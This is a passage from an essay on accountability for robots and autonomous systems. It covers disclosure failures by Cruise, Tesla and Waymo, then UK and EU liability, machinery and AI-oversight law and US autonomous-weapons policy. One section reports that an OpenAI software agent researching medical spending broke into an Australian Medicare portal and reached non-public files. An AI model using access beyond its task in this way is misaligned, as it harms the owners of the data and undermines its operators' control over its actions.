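On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. Companies rely on this manoeuvre to make a car safe without human help, but here it made her injuries worse.

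The car's cameras had recorded the dragging, and Cruise staff knew about it when they met officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

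Cruise disputed this and hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, concluded that Cruise had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. Staff had decided to rely on the video, so they did not describe the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive. Even by that account, Cruise relied on officials to notice the most important fact themselves over a poor video connection.

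Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Three penalties followed in 2024:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000, with an admission that Cruise had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation |

All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials, not for the collision. They totaled about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing its permits probably hurt Cruise far more. Cruise also recalled 950 cars to change what they do after a collision, so the dragging led to a correction once officials knew about it.

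### Tesla's redacted narratives

Each crash report to NHTSA includes a written account of what happened. A company can ask the agency to withhold this account from the public as confidential business information, and Tesla did so for its robotaxis until May 2026.

In the first two of the five remote-control collisions described earlier, the public could see that a Tesla taxi had hit something in Austin but, without the narratives, not that a remote operator had been driving it. The standard data fields evidently didn't show this, since Tesla did not list a remote operator as the driver until its report on the later Houston collision. The operator's part in the July 2025 collision stayed hidden for about ten months.

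Tesla told Senator Markey in a March 2026 letter that it limited remote driving to 10 mph. Readers of the letter couldn't have known that remote operators had already hit a fence and a construction barrier while driving within that limit.

NHTSA had the full reports and could act on them, but the redactions kept everyone else from asking why a person who could see the scene through cameras had driven into a fence. The redactions may even have harmed Tesla, because anyone who saw only the redacted reports would probably have blamed its software.

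### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV showed video of a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped school bus. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October in response to a media report. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 violations. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car passed the bus.

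No one was injured, and companies have to report crashes but not near misses, so a television station and school officials did much of the work of finding the problem. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been other cases. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's school system had recorded six cases by mid-November.

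*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation from its recall documents. The company had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car would stop for a school bus, calculate that it "may be impeding the school bus", and drive on to get out of the bus's way. Each rule is sensible alone, but the rule against holding up buses should never have outranked the rule to stay stopped while children cross.

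Waymo said it had corrected the software across its fleet by 17 November 2025, and in December it filed a recall covering just over 3,000 vehicles. A recall of driverless taxis can be a software update, so the cars kept working. On 20 November, the Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving there while children were getting on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to a district spokesperson cited in CBS News's *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). By 1 December, the district had recorded 20 violations. At least five happened after the fix Waymo reported, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

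NHTSA announced on 9 November 2026 that it had opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as wanting to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports". One possible cause is bad advice from a remote worker, as in the case Markey's office cited, and an update to the courtesy rule would not prevent that.

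Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. If its later updates explain this, the problem is under control, though it lasted about four months longer than the company first said. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars passed illegally, out of all those they met, which Waymo could presumably estimate from its cars' recordings.

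Waymo also points to its overall record, saying its cars have 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers do. According to NPR, independent analyses support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. That is a good reason not to ban the cars, but it doesn't explain why they kept passing buses.

### A software agent and the Medicare portal

Outsiders can have even less evidence when no machine is visible. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI software agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, but the company waited another 29 days to email the agency that runs the portal. It used an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff took almost 36 hours to notice the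 message, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and should have given notice much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

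### Scoring the four cases

The table rates each case on the three phases of accountability, in which someone gives information, answers questions about it, and faces a judgment.

| Case | Information | Debate | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian | Poor. Officials did not get a clear account from Cruise at first | Fair. Cruise commissioned and published an inquiry, but only after losing its permits | Good. Suspension, penalties and a recall |
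| Tesla's remote-control collisions | Fair. NHTSA had the full reports, but the public waited up to ten months | Poor. Tesla still does not disclose how often operators take control | Poor. No penalty or required correction has become public |
| Waymo and school buses | Fair. Much of it came from local media and school districts | Fair. NHTSA sent detailed questions, and Waymo explained the fault | Fair. A recall, whose success NHTSA is still examining |
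| OpenAI and Medicare | Poor. The company gave notice 83 days after the breach | Good. An executive answered questions in parliament | Unfinished. The government is considering whether the breach was illegal |

The Cruise case produced the firmest judgment because the DMV could take the cars off the road. The Austin school district had good evidence against Waymo but no such power, so Waymo could turn down its request, and a better recorder would not have changed that.

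### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies object, as Waymo did to Markey, that detailed disclosure would help their competitors. A full log might reveal how a car's software selects a maneuver, which took years of expensive work to develop. But an account of a taxi hitting a dumpster at 1 mph reveals very little about the software, and companies can tell the public who was driving without releasing the source code.

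Companies could also give the full log to a regulator in confidence and publish a summary. This would protect real secrets, but the regulator would need the log itself, not just a video that the company plays. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes a proposal from researchers that goes further and would require companies to disclose black-box information publicly.

Companies may record less if every record can be used against them. Aviation deals with this by separating safety investigations from blame. Winfield and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that authorities may not use information collected in major air-accident investigations to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. The same rule for robots might encourage frank answers, but an injured person would need another way to get the evidence. The Cruise penalties suggest that regulators could compromise by going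 easier on honest mistakes and punishing false or incomplete reports.

Privacy is a harder problem in a home. A recorder that takes a picture every ten seconds stores 8,640 a day, and some will show Rose getting dressed. It may also store what she says and what is said by visitors, who may not know the recorder exists.

Overwriting old entries limits the intrusion, and the manufacturer could encrypt the rest so that nobody can read it without Rose's consent or a court order. But overwriting entries too soon may erase the evidence. Aircraft recorders keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. If Rose's robot kept one day of data and her neighbour found her two days after she fell, the record of her fall would be gone.

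A button on the robot would let a neighbour or paramedic save the last day's record without displaying it, and Rose could decide later who sees it. The robot could also save the record automatically whenever it detects an accident, but that wouldn't have helped Rose, because her robot never detected her fall.

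## Which principles have become legal duties?

A company can ignore a principle with few consequences unless a law or a contract makes it binding. By December 2026, legislators had written several of the principles into law, but many of the duties that would affect robots most did not yet apply.

| Principle | Law or policy | Applying in December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named party answers for a vehicle | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Permits for pilot taxi services | Authorisation of self-driving cars, and immunity for the people in them |
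| Robots are safe products | EU Machinery Regulation | An older directive from 2006 | The regulation, from 20 January 2027 |
| Makers pay for defects | EU Product Liability Directive | New rules for products put on the market after 8 December 2026 | Nothing, but older products stay under the old rules |
| People can oversee the machine | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not yet applying | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
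| People keep control of weapons | US Directive 3000.09 | Internal military policy | A treaty, if states agree on one |

### An answerable company for each self-driving car

The EPSRC's fifth rule is only that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is stricter. A company, called the *authorised self-driving entity*, has to accept responsibility for how a car drives before the car may drive itself. The entity may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership of the two, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car commits a traffic offence or no longer passes the safety test, as Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* explains.

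A car that can travel with nobody ready to drive, such as a robotaxi, also needs a *licensed operator* to deal with problems during the journey. In other cars, the person in the driving seat becomes the *user-in-charge* when the self-driving feature is on. She commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. But she is still the driver for other legal purposes, so she may not be drunk and must pay any tolls.

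When a self-driving car needs a person to take over, it issues a *transition demand* and gives them a set time to respond, called the transition period. Suppose Priya is reading in her car at 70 mph on a motorway. The car is approaching roadworks it isn't authorised to drive through, so it gives her ten seconds to respond. A van has broken down in the lane ahead.

| When the car hits the van | Could a court convict Priya for the driving? | Who answers for the driving |
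|---|---|---|
| Before the transition demand | No | The self-driving entity |
| Six seconds after the demand, while she is still reading | No | The self-driving entity |
| Just after she takes the wheel, because the car left her no room to stop | No, if she reacts as a careful and competent driver would | The self-driving entity |
| Twelve seconds after the demand, because she kept reading | Yes, unless the car broke the rules for handling a driver who doesn't respond | Priya, or the entity if the exception applies |
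| A mile later, while she is driving | Yes, if she drove carelessly | Priya |

The van's driver should get compensation from an insurer in every case. If a car crashes while driving itself, a 2018 law requires the insurer to pay, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS. If the self-driving entity has broken a requirement, the government can also order it to make amends, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance".

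If the car had been a robotaxi, nobody inside would be responsible for its driving. In *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, Ashfords expects liability to fall on the licensed operator, the self-driving entity or possibly an insurer. The Act therefore narrows the list of parties who may be responsible, but not always to one.

The ten-second limit is invented, but the length of the real transition period will matter a lot. The slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's volunteers took more than 25 seconds to resume control. Under a ten-second limit, a driver that slow would lose immunity about 15 seconds before taking over. The exception for a car that handles the situation badly reduces this unfairness, but only if the driver can show what the car did.

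Priya would also have to prove that the car was driving itself and that the transition period had not ended. Only the car's data could show this to the second. Access to this data is one of the main questions the government has left open, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The Act's immunity covers only cars that nobody needs to monitor. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* quotes the definition, which excludes a car that a person watches "with a view to immediate driving intervention". Rafaela Vasquez and George McGee were both supposed to be watching the road, so the Act would have protected neither, and drivers who supervise imperfect systems can still become moral crumple zones.

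The Act does restrict how companies describe such systems. In July 2026 the government laid regulations before Parliament to reserve words such as "driverless" and "self-driving" for approved vehicles, according to the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026). The maximum penalty is two years in prison. "Autopilot" is not on the list, so a prosecutor would have to show that the name was likely to confuse people about what the car could do.

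No car could yet be authorised in October 2026, so the immunity protected nobody. The government first needed a finished statement of safety principles. It consulted until September on ten draft principles, which include following traffic law and interacting safely with the emergency services, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. The trade association techUK noted in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that Parliament still had to approve the final version.

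Self-driving taxi pilots can start sooner under separate permits. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) announced the regulations in April, including wider data sharing so that emergency crews know how to deal with the vehicles. Applications opened in May, and the first journeys are expected later in 2026, according to Business Motoring's *Government opens applications for self-driving taxi operations* (2026). Local transport authorities must consent, which gives them more power than the Austin school district had when it asked Waymo to stop.

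### Safety before a robot goes on sale

For robots other than road vehicles, the closest match to the EPSRC's third rule is the European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery*, 2023). It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks before selling it. The assessment must cover planned software updates and any changes in behaviour the machine is meant to learn. Anyone who later modifies the machine in a way that requires significant new protection must assess it again.

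Some of its requirements reflect old research on automation. One, reproduced on the compliance website Certifico, is that designers avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which Bainbridge warned about. A manufacturer would therefore struggle to justify a factory robot that depends on someone watching all day for a rare fault.

The regulation also requires a limited version of the event recorder. Safety software must store data each time it makes a decision, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the European farm-machinery association CEMA. But the regulation reserves these records for national authorities checking compliance, so an injured worker would need another way to get them.

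These duties apply from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. A robot that goes on the market before then has to meet only the 2006 directive.

### The engineering standards

According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, the regulation sets goals and leaves most of the technical details to standards. Manufacturers may choose another method, but those that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

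The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. The first part covers the robot itself. The second covers the installation, including fences, tools and the space where people work, because a safe robot arm can become dangerous when fitted with a knife. This is close to Murphy and Woods's idea of judging the whole human–robot work system. The new edition also covers cybersecurity and incorporates rules for robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on how hard they may press or strike someone.

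BS 8611, a British guide published in 2016 and revised in 2023, extends risk assessment to *ethical hazards* such as deception, loss of privacy and excessive dependence on a robot. For example, a designer would ask how likely an elderly user is to mistake a companion robot's programmed affection for real feeling, and what would reduce that risk. The guide follows the EPSRC principles in making people responsible for robots. It also gives designers a method, which the principles lack, but it is voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

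Cutting the power, a familiar safety measure, is unreliable for robots that balance, including most humanoids. A factory arm's brakes can hold it still without power, but a two-legged robot may collapse onto whoever switched it off. It might instead have to put down its load, crouch and then switch off, which takes time and requires its software to keep working during an emergency. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. A factory that buys such a robot in the meantime can't assume that following ISO 10218 deals with the danger of a fall.

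### Compensation after an injury

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states had until 9 December to put it into national law. It deals with most of the problem that led the European Parliament to consider electronic persons, in which a delivery robot learns a dangerous route and knocks down a pedestrian. Her claim against the manufacturer would go roughly like this:

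1. Software counts as a product, so the manufacturer can't argue that a fault in the code falls outside the law. When the court decides whether the robot was defective, it has to consider the robot's ability to keep learning.
2. The pedestrian presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records, such as the robot's route log, in a form that she can understand.
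3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose them, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also does so if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
4. If she has the records but the technology makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she may only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.
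5. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. But it can't escape liability by saying that a software defect arose after the sale if the software was still under its control. A manufacturer that can send the robot updates has that control.

The pedestrian can therefore sue someone who is able to pay, and the robot doesn't have to become a legal person. If a passer-by had kicked the robot off course, the manufacturer would still owe her the same amount, although her own carelessness could reduce it. In *Benavides*, an American jury made Tesla pay only a third of the compensation, but under this directive a manufacturer in a similar position could owe the victims the full amount.

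The manufacturer still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence in some cases. For learning robots, lawyers will probably argue over whether a route nobody predicted was still a foreseeable risk.

The directive also requires the company to disclose only the evidence it already has, and does not require it to record anything. If the delivery robot kept no log, the pedestrian would have to use witnesses and perhaps street camera footage to show that a defect was likely. Because the directive is about products, it would not usually make a hospital liable for using a sound robot badly, as in Boddington's example.

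### Oversight on paper

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design *high-risk* AI systems so that people can supervise them effectively. This legal category includes some safety-related AI in products. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override it, stop it safely, and stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

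This is better than only requiring a person to be present, as Uber did in Tempe, but Article 14 does not set a response time or limit how many machines one person may supervise. A robot company could provide an excellent stop button and still give one worker so many robots that she reaches it too late. Someone would then have to argue that the oversight was not effective.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as some AI for hiring. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed the duties because standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

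Under the same regulation, Article 14 no longer applies directly to most machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. That is a fair description of the plan, but robot manufacturers can't design to the new wording until the Commission has written it.

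If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk product before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This spares companies from having to redesign products already on sale, but it also gives them a reason to release a model just before the deadline and then avoid major improvements.

### Weapons and human judgement

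The EPSRC's first rule allows robots designed to kill when national security requires it. The AI Act also exempts military systems. In the United States, a Defense Department policy, Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

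The directive requires realistic testing, and it requires senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops use them. It does not require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and then let the weapon find targets itself. This may be the only practical arrangement for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because a person would be too slow to approve each shot.

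The same wording could cover Sparrow's aircraft, which bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The commander used judgement in choosing the mission, but that did not help the aircraft recognise a surrender. The directive is also an internal policy, so the department can revise it without a vote in Congress, and it gives the soldiers' families no right to compensation.

In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Red Cross wants to ban those that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to limit what the rest can target and where and for how long they can be used. In November 2025, 156 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN committee, and five, including the United States and Russia, opposed it. The resolution was not binding, and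 no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in December 2026.

A treaty would be harder for one government to abandon quietly, and it could protect people on both sides of a war. But if the main military powers refused to join, it would mostly restrict countries less likely to build these weapons. The directive already applies to a major military power, which decides for itself what "appropriate" means.

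### The missing register

None of these laws creates the general register of robots that the EPSRC group discussed and the European Parliament suggested for advanced robots. Britain's register of authorised vehicles covers only cars and their self-driving features. The AI Act provides for a database of certain high-risk systems, but it would list types of software rather than individual robots. The rules for drones come closest, since Britain and the EU require many drone owners to register as operators and put their operator number on the drone.

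European law does more to identify a robot's maker than its owner. Under the Machinery Regulation, the instructions must give the manufacturer's name and address. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person who can't identify a liable company in the EU can ask the shop or other distributor to name one. If the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month, it becomes liable itself. This gives distributors a reason to keep records and may make a register less necessary for compensation.

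Someone who needs to stop a robot that is blocking a hospital entrance needs the operator's telephone number rather than the address of a factory. A visible number that leads to the operator would be enough. Governments could start with robots that move around public places, since registering every robot vacuum cleaner would cost much more and help very few people.

None of these laws requires every robot to carry an ethical black box or adopts Pasquale's rule that robots should assist professionals rather than replace them.

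### Too much law for makers, or too little for homes

Manufacturers have some good reasons to complain. About 98% of companies in the EU's machinery sector are small or medium-sized, with fewer people to handle paperwork. A small company selling a robot that uses a camera to detect people could have faced the machinery and AI rules at the same time. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes this kind of overlap. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects that changes to the high-risk category may also make independent assessments more expensive, although manufacturers can still assess lower-risk machines themselves.

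The complaint is strongest where the law imposes a duty before anyone has explained how to comply. The EU itself concluded that late standards had made the burden "heavier than expected". Postponing a duty for that reason seems sensible, as long as it isn't postponed again. The complaint is weaker against the Product Liability Directive. Courts may order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, they can protect trade secrets, and a company pays only if it is liable for a defect. Its insurance may cost more, but injured people would otherwise bear more of the cost.

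Critics on the other side think the British framework may leave too much out. Two lawyers, Clinch and Chamberlayne, object in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the draft safety principles don't expressly cover cyber resilience, data collection or monitoring. techUK prefers a short statement but wants the government to publish a map of the other rules that deal with such concerns. The map would help readers find those rules and show whether any are missing.

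Legal duties to prevent accidents are weakest for home robots. The Machinery Regulation excludes most household appliances, including those with Wi-Fi, because other EU rules cover their electrical and radio safety. Robot vacuum cleaners are probably excluded. A humanoid that folds laundry and helps its owner out of a chair is harder to classify. If it counts as machinery, its designer must allow for the owner's lack of expertise, and its safety software must store its decisions. Those duties don't apply if it counts as a household appliance.

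Article 14 may not apply to the humanoid either. AI in a product generally counts as high-risk only if the product needs an independent assessment before sale, and manufacturers can assess many home products themselves. So the same robot could face stricter rules in a factory, where trained workers can stay behind a fence, than in the home of a frail person who lives alone.

The Product Liability Directive covers both places. Suppose Rose buys a new robot, and it too fails to call for help when she falls. A court must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. That should make her claim easier if the company sold the robot as a fall alarm. If the company sold it as a companion that can also make calls, she would have a harder case. She might also have no log to support her claim, since the directive doesn't require the robot to keep one.
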